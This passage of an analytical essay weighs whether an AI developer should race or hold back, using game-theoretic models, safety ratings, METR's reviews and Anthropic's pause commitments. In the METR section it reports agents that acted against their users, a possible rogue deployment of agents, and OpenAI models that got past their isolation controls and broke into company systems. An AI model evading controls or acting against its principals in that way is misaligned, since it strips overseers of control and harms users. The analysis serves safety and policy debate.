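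60% × 10% + 40% × R = 6% + 0.4 × R.

This equals 30% when R is 60%. Going first lowers the total risk only if the rival's own risk is higher than that, which makes the rival twice as dangerous as the developer in a hurry and six times as dangerous as the developer after a year's work. The threshold depends heavily on how likely the rival is to arrive:

| Chance that the rival arrives during the year | Going first is safer only if the rival's risk exceeds |
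|---|---|
| 20% | no possible figure |
| 25% | 90% |
| 40% | 60% |
| 60% | 43% |
| 80% | 35% |
| 100% | 30% |

When the rival's chance of arriving is below about 22%, waiting is safer even if the rival's system would certainly cause a catastrophe.

A rival could reach the 60% threshold through carelessness alone. If it is as careful as the hurried developer, with a 30% chance of losing control, it would also need a 43% chance of misusing the system catastrophically once it had control. For someone who thinks a lasting dictatorship is half as bad as extinction, that chance would have to be 86%. Both figures assume that the developer would never misuse its own system. If the developer has a 10% chance of doing so, the threshold for the rival's total risk rises from 60% to 64%.

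The developer can also make the rival less dangerous. Amodei's plan for Anthropic, which he calls the "Race to the Top", is to publish safety methods and show that responsible practices attract staff and customers, so that competitors copy them. When recruits choose Anthropic for a responsible practice, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Suppose this lowered a rival's risk from 70% to 50%. In the example, the risk of waiting would fall from 34% to 26%, and waiting would become safer than going first. The case for hurrying therefore weakens as the plan succeeds. Amodei writes that the plan does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, though he admits that it works better for a company in the lead and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

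### What outsiders have found

No one has measured whether any developer is twice as dangerous as another. The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, for which a non-profit asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies. The scores run from 0 to 4.3:

| Company | Country | Overall | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ (2.66) | D+ |
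| OpenAI | US | C (2.28) | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US and UK | C (2.01) | D |
| Meta | US | D+ (1.32) | F |
| Z.ai | China | D− (0.88) | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− (0.87) | F |
| xAI | US | F (0.65) | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | F |
| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | F |

The last column relates most closely to loss of control. It covers companies' plans for extreme risks, their monitoring of AI inside the company, and their safety research. Companies differ much less in this column because even the leaders do badly.

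On these grades, the best American companies are more careful than the Chinese ones. But Elon Musk's xAI scored below both Z.ai and Alibaba, and the institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. If the American government kept its companies racing to beat China, it would be helping xAI as well as Anthropic.

The index has serious limits as a guide to whether the rival would be worse. The reviewers worked mainly from public documents, so a secretive company looks careless even if it isn't, and the institute had to assume the documents were truthful. Z.ai was the only Chinese company that answered the institute's questions. Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 alarmed Americans in July, isn't in the index. The institute also gives companies credit for endorsing a 2025 statement against building superintelligence that the institute itself organised. Nobody knows how to convert a grade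 of D+ or F into a probability of catastrophe.

A newer and narrower rating, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 1, 2026), tests how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, including when users try to trick them. This helps in judging the danger from criminals, but a model that refuses every request for a bioweapon can still escape from its developer.

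Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, access to their most capable internal models for a joint assessment in the spring of 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that agents inside the companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. This is good evidence that the problem is common to the leading American companies, but it doesn't show how they compare, and it covers no Chinese company.

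METR's later work on Anthropic is hard to compare with its work on OpenAI, because METR asked different questions and had different access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from its models had been low in July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards. The low risk is therefore little evidence about which developer would be safer with a more capable model. The review was also light, since it relied entirely on Anthropic's own internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing.

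In November, METR had much more access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found the catastrophic risk from the July models low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. For the companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. That may well be a responsible reason, but it means that, because of competition, the public can't see some of the evidence it would need to judge which developers are careful.

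According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days in OpenAI's offices investigating the attack on Hugging Face, concentrating on one week in July. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* that its models had got round the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and had also broken into parts of the company's own systems.

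This seems worse than Anthropic's four cases, because OpenAI's models broke through a barrier and Anthropic's models faced none. But the number of incidents a company reports depends on how hard it looks. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It found the fourth in August while gathering records to share with METR, then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. If it had stopped looking after the first search, it would have reported three incidents instead of four.

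In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that METR can be a real check on Anthropic. He argues that bank supervision works because the law puts supervisors in banks and regulators can impose large fines. Evaluators who work in a company's offices at its invitation, for a fraction of its engineers' pay, will eventually apply for jobs there, he says. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books. METR's reviews are some evidence against this, since a captured auditor would be unlikely to attribute Anthropic's low risk to its models' limitations. But Anthropic decided which evidence the public could see, and the reviews don't answer Karpf's point about legal authority.

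### Laboratories founded to be safer than the last one

Without good outside evidence, developers rely heavily on their opinion of themselves. The history of the leading laboratories gives some idea of how far to trust that opinion.

On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He gave no reason in the email for thinking that Google would do it worse. Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory, the year before. Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation, and they launched OpenAI that December. The email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

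OpenAI's founders soon began to worry about each other. In September 2017, when Musk wanted control of a new for-profit company, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to him that they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create an AGI dictatorship. They said it was therefore a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. Musk left OpenAI's board a few months later.

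Dario Amodei worked at Google before he became OpenAI's vice president of research and helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3, according to The Singju Post's transcript *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He left with several colleagues, and they founded Anthropic in 2021. He now says they thought a company that built AI carefully could make the total risk lower than if the company didn't exist. Musk started xAI in 2023, complaining that OpenAI had abandoned its purpose. In November 2023, Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman, who was back within days. Sutskever left in 2024 to found Safe Superintelligence, which planned to make nothing else until it had made a safe superintelligence.

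In about nine years, distrust of one laboratory had helped to produce four more. Some of the founders may have been right. The index ranks Anthropic above OpenAI, and OpenAI above Google DeepMind, as one would expect if each new laboratory was more careful than the one its founders distrusted. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have a C, and xAI has an F. If the reviewers are roughly right, OpenAI, which was Altman's "someone other than Google", turned out about as careful as Google. Each founding also gave the other developers another competitor to fear.

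Even people who have seen a developer's care from the inside have not always been persuaded by it. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that safety researchers publicly quit both OpenAI and Anthropic in the same week in February 2026, warning of the risks.

### The unilateralist's curse

Vanity might explain some of this, but the pattern could appear even if every founder were modest and sincere. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg showed why in a 2016 paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

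In their model, any one of several people can take an action alone, and it affects everyone as soon as one of them does. The action has a true value, which may be negative. Nobody knows this value, so each person estimates it with some random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. A harmful action will therefore be taken if just one person overestimates its value by enough, even if everyone else judges it correctly. The person who acts will tend to be the one who overrates the action most.

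Suppose that starting a laboratory would do harm worth minus 1, and that each possible founder's error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single founder will wrongly think it worthwhile 16% of the time. With five possible founders, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − 0.84⁵ ≈ 58%,

and with ten it is 82%. No founder has become more reckless or less intelligent. If the five instead averaged their estimates and acted on the result, they would go ahead only about 1% of the time.

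As a remedy, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest giving weight to what the others think, either by talking to them or by considering what their inaction implies. Bidders at an auction do something similar when they realise that the winner is usually whoever overestimated the prize. Suppose one of the five founders puts the value at plus 0.5 and knows that the other four have considered the same question and declined. If all five are equally good judges, the most likely true value is about minus 0.9, and that founder should decline too.

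The model fits the founding of laboratories better than it fits the race between them. Founders of an AI company can see how many capable people have decided against starting one. Once several companies are racing, each sees the others building, but this is very weak evidence that they agree building is wise if each is building because the others are. In the model, people also make errors independently, whereas AI researchers read the same papers and talk to the same people. If they all make the same mistake, adding more researchers hardly raises the chance that someone acts, but consulting one another hardly helps either.

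Self-assessment also goes wrong when a developer compares itself with a rival, because a flattering view of itself distorts both sides of the comparison. If the developer in the earlier example thinks its own hurried system carries a 30% risk, it should go first when the rival's risk is above 60%. If its own system's true risk is 40%, and all else is equal, that threshold rises to 85%. A developer that slightly underestimates its own risk therefore greatly underestimates how dangerous the rival must be to justify going first.

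### When the comparison is right

Still, a developer that thinks itself safer than a rival is sometimes right. The physicists who feared a German bomb in 1939 misjudged how close Germany would get, but they were right that it would have been worse for Hitler to have one than for Roosevelt to. Today, a company with a large safety team and outside evaluators can sincerely believe that it is more careful than xAI, and the published evidence supports this.

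A developer can't avoid the comparison by humbly refusing to judge its rivals, either. If it treats every rival as exactly as dangerous as itself, it has put the rival's risk at 30%, and in the example waiting is then never worse than going first. Waiting may be the right decision, but the developer has based it on an assumption about the rival that is false if the rival has no safety team. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg's model also applies where any one person can block something valuable, in which case the person who underrates it most will tend to block it.

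So the developer has to compare its own risk with its rival's, but it can guard against flattering itself. It can write down beforehand what evidence would show that it was no safer than its rival, and it can ask people who would gain nothing from its going first. It can also check how large the difference must be to justify going first. Suppose it puts the rival's risk at 80%, well above the 60% threshold, and its own at 30%. If half of that 50-point difference comes from thinking too badly of the rival, the rival's true risk is 55%, and the developer should wait.

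## What one actor's restraint does to its rivals' choices

The comparison of risks so far and premise (4) both assume that our holding back does not change what the rival does. But a rival that is hurrying because of us might slow down if we stopped, and one that was content to follow us might see a chance to take the lead.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

People who think a race is inevitable usually model it as a prisoner's dilemma, a view that *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes and disputes. In this model, two countries each choose whether to race. Each does best by racing alone and worst by holding back alone, and both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. But each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race.

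Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep their places, and a hunter who doesn't trust the others to stay will go after a hare instead. In this game, each country most wants neither to race, and it races only if it expects the other to.

The table gives our own payoffs in each game. The third row is an invented, milder stag hunt.

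| Game | Both hold back | We race alone | Both race | We hold back alone | Holding back is better if the rival's chance of doing so is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | no possible figure |
| Trust dilemma of Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 11% |
| Milder stag hunt | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 50% |

The last column comes from comparing average payoffs. If the rival holds back with probability p, then in the second row holding back brings us 10p on average and racing brings 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is better once p is above one in nine. The worse a race is compared with mutual restraint, the less sure each side needs to be that the other will hold back, which is why Katzke and Futerman think an agreement could survive fairly poor inspection.

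Premise (4) is right if the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma that they play once, because a rival that sees us stop still does best by carrying on. In a stag hunt, the premise is wrong, because a rival that sees us stop and believes it does best by stopping too, so one country could end the race by stopping first.

Katja Grace argued in *Time* in 2023 that AI is no ordinary arms race. A country can win an ordinary arms race by getting ahead, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself, in which case even the fastest developer loses by rushing. She added that the arms-race picture ignores the players' ability to talk to each other, make promises and ask governments for rules. It also leaves out how much slower work improves safety, how far one party's safety research protects everyone, and whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster. Her argument shows that nobody can know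 which game they are in without estimating these quantities, which people who call AI an arms race seldom try to do. It doesn't establish that the race is a stag hunt.

### Does racing defeat its own aims?

Whether the race is a stag hunt depends largely on how good it would be to race alone and win. Katzke and Futerman argue that it would be very dangerous. They assume, as supporters of racing already do, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this.

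If both are true, a nuclear-armed rival would regard an American project as a threat to its survival, and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. If the United States completed the project anyway, it would have to control a hastily built system that could, by assumption, defeat a great power's armed forces. If it did keep control, the few people in charge would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as over foreigners, which could endanger the democracy the project was meant to protect. Rendall and colleagues also expect a race to make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

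This is a strong reply to someone who fully accepts both assumptions. It is weaker against someone who thinks superintelligence would be very useful to an army without being decisive, or that Chinese leaders don't yet take the idea seriously. Katzke and Futerman would answer that such a person has less reason to race, which is true, but that person still has some reason to.

Even if racing is dangerous, holding back may not be safer, as one of their own examples shows. The United States is about to build a superintelligence and thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control. If it doesn't build, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will, with a result it considers just as bad. A government that cares only about its own survival will build. But the 20% is a forecast of what China would do after an American halt. If the halt lowered that chance below 10%, the same government would hold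 back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. They lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1, because racing raises the risk of war and of losing control. They lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not be able to dominate anyone. They think a country one step ahead might have no decisive advantage if it needs to be fifteen steps ahead, and rivals can steal a model or sabotage a project before the gap grows that wide.

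They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, because racing alone and mutual restraint are then both worth 3. Racing is no longer strictly dominant, but it is still weakly dominant on these numbers, since it is as good as holding back if the rival holds back and better if the rival races. They rely on the further benefits of cooperation to break the tie. They could also have lowered the value of racing alone again, since a country with no competitors can still lose control of its system. Any value below 3 turns the game into a stag hunt.

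They are blunter about premise (4). They don't believe any opponent is certain to race no matter what, so they take no position on whether a country should race against one. A country that races persuades its rival that restraint is hopeless, and predicting a race can bring one about. In July 2025 they also denied that a race was under way, because governments were investing little in frontier AI and researchers still moved freely between countries and companies. That denial is harder to defend after a year in which an American Treasury secretary said that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead.

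### How much care a rival can afford

A rival usually decides how careful to be as well as whether to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known model of that decision. In the model, each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

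A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to every other team, where e stands for enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everybody. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would be worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). So the second team stays behind as long as

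s ≤ Δ/e.

How careful the leader can be without being overtaken depends on its lead and the second team's enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, its safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.25, the same lead supports a safety of 0.8 and a 20% chance of disaster. A leader that exceeds this limit makes things worse, because it tempts the second team to cut corners and overtake.

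These are the average chances of disaster when μ is 1:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, the danger is lowest when teams don't know where they stand, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that doesn't know it is behind has no special reason to take extra risks. More enmity between teams always increases the danger, and adding teams usually does too.

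The model also implies, though they don't say so, that the effect of one team's withdrawal depends on how many rivals remain. If there are two teams and one withdraws, the other has nobody left to beat and takes full precautions, so premise (4) is entirely false in that case. But if the leader of five teams withdraws, at full enmity and with everyone's capability known, the second team takes the lead, and on average it is exactly as far ahead of the third as the old leader was ahead of it. The chance of disaster therefore stays at 83%. A government that thinks it has one serious rival can thus expect stopping to reduce the risk more than a company with four rivals can.

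All of this assumes that full precautions make a system safe. If, as some believe, present methods would make any superintelligence lethal, then one built by a careful last team would be lethal too. The model also doesn't include time, so the remaining team never loses patience, runs out of money or faces a new competitor.

Its winner-takes-all rule is another strong assumption, because even a slightly higher score guarantees a win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, vary how much a small advantage improves a state's chances, which they call the decisiveness of the race. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. When states learn each other's capabilities, some find that they are far apart and compete less, while others find that they are close and drop nearly all their precautions. On balance, this is safer than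 each state knowing only its own capabilities, unless the race is very decisive. The paper also notes that a state which overestimates its rival may put too much into speed and raise the risk for everyone, so a developer that exaggerates the Chinese threat to win funding may make the race more dangerous.

A long halt by the leader could still backfire, because it makes catching up easier for the rival. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), the state that is behind leaves a risky technology unused unless it catches up, provided the two states are only moderately hostile or the one behind isn't very capable.

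Roussel and colleagues try to work out when each kind of response is likely. They assume that racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, and vary how bad a catastrophe would be and how far apart the two states are. They find three situations besides the one they call Trust. In Safe Harmony, both states fear a catastrophe so much that each pauses whatever the other does. In Preemption, which is most common when the two are nearly level, both race. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races to take advantage of the pause. Premise (4) is true in Subversion, but the leader pauses anyway because it is far enough ahead to expect to win at the slower pace. The American companies are only weeks apart, so their position looks most like Preemption. The gap between the United States and China is wider, which makes the other situations more plausible there.

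### What people do in a laboratory race

The models assume players who calculate. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people race in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each Unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

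People did not play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and cautious people did not play more safely than bold ones, though the researchers had predicted both. The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one, which raised the odds by roughly 80 to 90% in the fullest statistical models. Players tended to take fewer risks when they were ahead and more when they were behind, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker.

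This is some evidence against premise (4), because people responded to restraint with restraint. It also suggests why restraint may not last. A player who holds back alone falls behind, and falling behind makes people reckless. The researchers looked for these patterns after their main predictions failed, so the results need to be replicated before anyone relies on them. The setback in the experiment hurt only the player who had taken the risks, whereas losing control of a superintelligence would hurt the careful player too.

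### Small steps that invite a response

In his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way out of the nuclear arms race that needed neither a treaty nor surrender. Under his strategy, called graduated reciprocation in tension reduction (GRIT), one government announces a small conciliatory step, explains that it is part of a deliberate policy, and takes it on the promised date whether or not the other side has agreed to anything. It also invites the other side to respond in whatever way it chooses.

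The step must be easy to check and must leave the country able to retaliate against a nuclear attack. If the rival doesn't respond, the government takes a few more small steps before giving up, because a suspicious rival will treat the first one as a trick. If the rival does respond, the government takes larger steps. If the rival takes advantage, the government does just enough to restore its position and then tries again.

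President Kennedy did something close to this in June 1963, when he said in a speech at American University that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere so long as other states did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and the Soviet Union stopped jamming most Western broadcasts. Eight weeks after the speech, American, British and Soviet ministers signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

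It is hard to say how much of this the halt caused. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments the previous October, and Kennedy announced in the same speech that the Soviet Union had already agreed to talks in Moscow. Both countries had recently finished large series of tests, so they gave up little by stopping, and they went on testing underground for decades. An earlier halt, which the two countries and Britain began in late 1958 without a treaty, ended in September 1961 when the Soviet Union suddenly resumed with dozens of tests, including the largest bomb ever exploded. The United States knew at once, because explosions of that kind are impossible to hide.

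In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the army to destroy its stocks. The Soviet Union dropped its objections to a separate treaty on germ weapons in 1971 and signed one in 1972, which had no provision for inspections. Soviet officials then secretly expanded their programme behind civilian-looking institutes, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the Soviet government blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the work only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

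So for about seventeen years the Soviet Union appeared to have responded by signing the treaty, while it was in fact building up its germ weapons. Nixon's decision was still defensible. His advisers thought germ weapons added little to the power of a country with thousands of nuclear weapons, and that legitimizing germ weapons would mainly help poorer states, so the United States lost little when the Soviets cheated.

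A developer that cheated on a halt to frontier training might gain a great deal from a superintelligence, and its cheating would be only partly visible. Katzke and Futerman point out that a project to build one would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see, but they concede that better algorithms or training spread over many sites would make the project harder to spot. Satellite photographs also can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Cheating would therefore be harder to detect than a bomb test but easier to detect than work in a germ laboratory.

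### Anthropic changes its promise

Anthropic's first scaling policy, in 2023, included a promise to pause if its models became dangerous faster than it could put safeguards in place. In February 2026, the company replaced its promise to pause alone with commitments to publish regular risk reports and a safety roadmap. The new version separately listed what Anthropic thought the whole industry should do.

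Its main reason was premises (3) and (4) together. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would no longer be able to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were blazing ahead. The company also said that a single firm couldn't meet some of the strictest safeguards, and that governments had shown little interest in regulation. It still intended to delay in a narrower case, if it believed both that it was in the lead and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

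Anthropic had stopped offering to hold back first and was saying that it would hold back if others did. That is a reasonable position in a stag hunt, but if every developer adopts it, each will wait for the others to go first and none will hold back. In June the company called for a global mechanism for pausing, which a developer in that position needs.

By September Amodei again favored unilateral steps, though much smaller ones than a pause. Under his plan, companies would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees, then democratic governments and their companies would agree on the pace of progress, and finally the United States would seek an agreement with China. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting the evaluators, without waiting for anyone else. In 2023 he had thought a slowdown made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about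 alignment from them, and he compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

In November Amodei announced a larger step, a delay from November to January in pretraining Anthropic's next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he also called for legislation. Amodei wrote that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security first, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He also committed Anthropic to try waiting 14 days between having a new model and using it to help build the next one. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

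### How much time the steps buy

Lifland put these measures through the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress:

| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the acceleration | about 2 weeks for AI that fully automates AI research, and about 4 weeks for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
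| 60 to 90-day wait for every improved model, from January 2027 | about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months for the same two milestones |

The first figure is tiny because Anthropic's staff can spend the six weeks improving methods and then use them in the run. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates this delay. All the figures are medians of very wide ranges. The second row also assumes that Anthropic keeps to an experiment for as long as progress is speeding up, when it would have the most to lose by doing so.

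Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland could both be right, because releasing a model six weeks late may lose a company customers while hardly changing when anyone builds a dangerous system. That combination makes the delay quite a good signal, and one of the size Osgood favored, since a step is more believable when the company gives something up to take it.

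However, a signal works only if rivals can recognize it. In the comments under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether outsiders could tell the delay from an ordinary cycle, in which a company finishes some pretraining and moves its computers to later stages of training. Another replied that an insider would expose a fake. That may be so, but a competitor deciding whether to give up six weeks of its own would want more than the hope of a whistleblower. The embedded evaluators may therefore matter more than the delay, because they could confirm that it is real.

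### What the others did

On September 29, companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which called for measures similar to Anthropic's evaluators across the industry. On December 3, according to Reuters, the White House gave six companies until the end of the month to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Amodei welcomed the government's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. On the day of his November essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported.

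This looks like the pattern Osgood hoped for, with a small step, a public response and talk of larger steps. But the attack on Hugging Face had caused wide alarm that summer, and it would have pushed governments towards auditors even if Anthropic hadn't invited any in. OpenAI had also slowed down in the autumn, before Anthropic announced its delay, because of safety problems with its own models. And proposing shared limits is still some way from observing them.

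Rivals copy a developer's haste as well as its restraint. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Anthropic's strategy is to race towards superintelligence while setting an example of safety, and that this induces others to do both. If its example can spread good practices, it can presumably spread haste too. Anthropic can't consistently claim that competitors copy its safety work and also that they would ignore it if it stopped development. It could reply that they copy what attracts staff and customers, and that stopping attracts neither. That is a fair reply for a permanent halt but less convincing for a short one, since some researchers would probably like to work for a company that had shown it could stop.

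### A pause that ends if nobody follows

In a reply to Scott Alexander's essay against unilateral pauses, Irving says he thinks the usual objections apply only to the crudest version of such a pause. Under his plan, a company stops its frontier training runs and resumes them if nobody follows. The pause could also cover smaller-scale capabilities research. The company defines the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating a definition that suits every company. It then offers to adapt the definition so that others can join.

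Such a pause can work even in a prisoner's dilemma, because the players face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose, for illustration, that the payoffs in the first row of the earlier table arrive every month. A company that pauses alone for a month gets 0 instead of the 2 it would have got from racing. If its rival then joins, both get 3 a month instead of 2. If a year remains after that first month, the attempt is worth making when the rival's chance of joining is above one in six. The rival also has a reason to join, because if it kept racing, it would benefit from the other's pause for only a month.

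A conditional pause is harder to justify when superintelligence is close. If it is two months away, losing a month may decide who wins, and there isn't time for a year of cooperation to make up for the loss. A conditional pause is therefore least risky early on, when companies feel the least need for one.

Lifland describes the AI Futures Project's plan, which applies the same idea to the American government. The government would pause, negotiate with China, and resume only if the talks failed. Because the pause would bind every American company, the nearest remaining rival would be at least half a year behind rather than a few weeks, so the country could keep trying for longer than Anthropic could.

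Both plans need someone to judge whether the others have responded. Irving argues that it is no easier to get a company to promise a conditional pause than an unconditional one, even though a conditional pause commits the company to less, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence.

A rival's silence can be ambiguous. In an example with invented numbers, Anthropic pauses and thinks there is a 30% chance that OpenAI has quietly paused too. Two months pass without a new OpenAI model. This is 90% likely if OpenAI has paused, but 50% likely if it hasn't, because companies often go two months between major releases. The chance that OpenAI has paused rises only to 44%, which in the milder stag hunt is too low for Anthropic to keep pausing. If evaluators inside OpenAI then report no frontier training, and would miss such training only 5% of the time, the chance rises to 94%.

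Failed talks are at least public, but they are also hard to interpret. Chinese negotiators might be stalling to gain time, or they might be sincere while a Chinese company races ahead on its own. An American president who wanted to resume development could find evidence of bad faith in almost any negotiation, while one who had staked their reputation on the talks could excuse bad faith for too long.

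A company or government could limit this by publishing, before it pauses, what would count as a response and when it will decide whether to resume. That makes the threat to resume more credible and reduces wishful thinking. But it also lets a rival know how long it has to wait. If the pause ends on March 1, a competitor can make encouraging statements until the end of February, unless the terms require it to admit inspectors well before then.

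## Pivotal acts and other plans to use a lead

After one developer builds a safe superintelligence, its rivals still have the chips, staff and reasons to build their own. Going first averts the harm only if it stops these later builders or protects people from what they build. This condition is part of premise (5), but people who make the argument often leave it out.

### The builder who comes second

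Take the developer whose system carries a 30% risk of catastrophe if it builds now. Suppose it succeeds, and there is then a 40% chance that someone else builds a superintelligence with a 50% risk. The total risk of building now is

30% + 70% × 40% × 50% = 44%,

compared with 30% if success settled the matter. If the chance of a later builder is above 57%, the total exceeds 50%, which was the risk of letting the rival build. The developer would then do better to hold back even if it knew that the rival would go ahead, as long as nobody came after the rival.

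Another developer might build superintelligence after the first one does. If later builders add the same danger whoever goes first, they make every option worse in the same proportion, and the developer should still build now only if the rival is more than 50% likely to build that year. But the most likely later builder is the rival itself, which can't come second if it has already built. If we therefore leave the risk from the rival's attempt at 50% and add the later builder's risk only to the developer's own attempts, the break-even chance of the rival building that year rises from 50% to 73%.

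The 40% was also a chance that came only once. If it came every year, the total risk after five years would be 77%. A first builder could lower the danger in more than one way:

| What the first builder does about a single later builder | Total risk of building now |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 44% |
| Halves the chance that anyone else builds | 37% |
| Sets up defences that cut the later system's risk from 50% to 10% | 33% |
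| Stops everyone else | 30% |

The United States built the first atomic bombs in 1945. For four years it had the only ones, which gave it a means of stopping other countries from making any. In 1946 it proposed an international authority that would control atomic energy everywhere, after which it would give up its own bombs. The Soviet Union refused, and tested a bomb in August 1949. Britain followed in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. American leaders had a large lead but were unwilling to use force to stop other countries, so building the bomb first did not let them control who built it next.

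### One act to stop the rest

Eliezer Yudkowsky's answer to the later builder is the pivotal act. People now mostly use the term for a single large action, usually done with AI, that stops others from building dangerous AI. "Pivotal" originally described any event, good or catastrophic, that would make a large difference a billion years later, but by late 2021 researchers were using it only for good ones. They kept the definition strict so that people couldn't apply it to every useful project. An AI that helped mathematicians prove theorems wouldn't qualify, but one that scanned the brains of fifty researchers and ran the copies at 10,000 times normal speed might, because the copies would get a century to work on alignment every four days.

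Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips companies use to train AI. He doesn't recommend this. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he uses it as a stand-in for the real act, which he thinks would take slightly less power. He later said he chose the example to be frank about how frightening such acts are.

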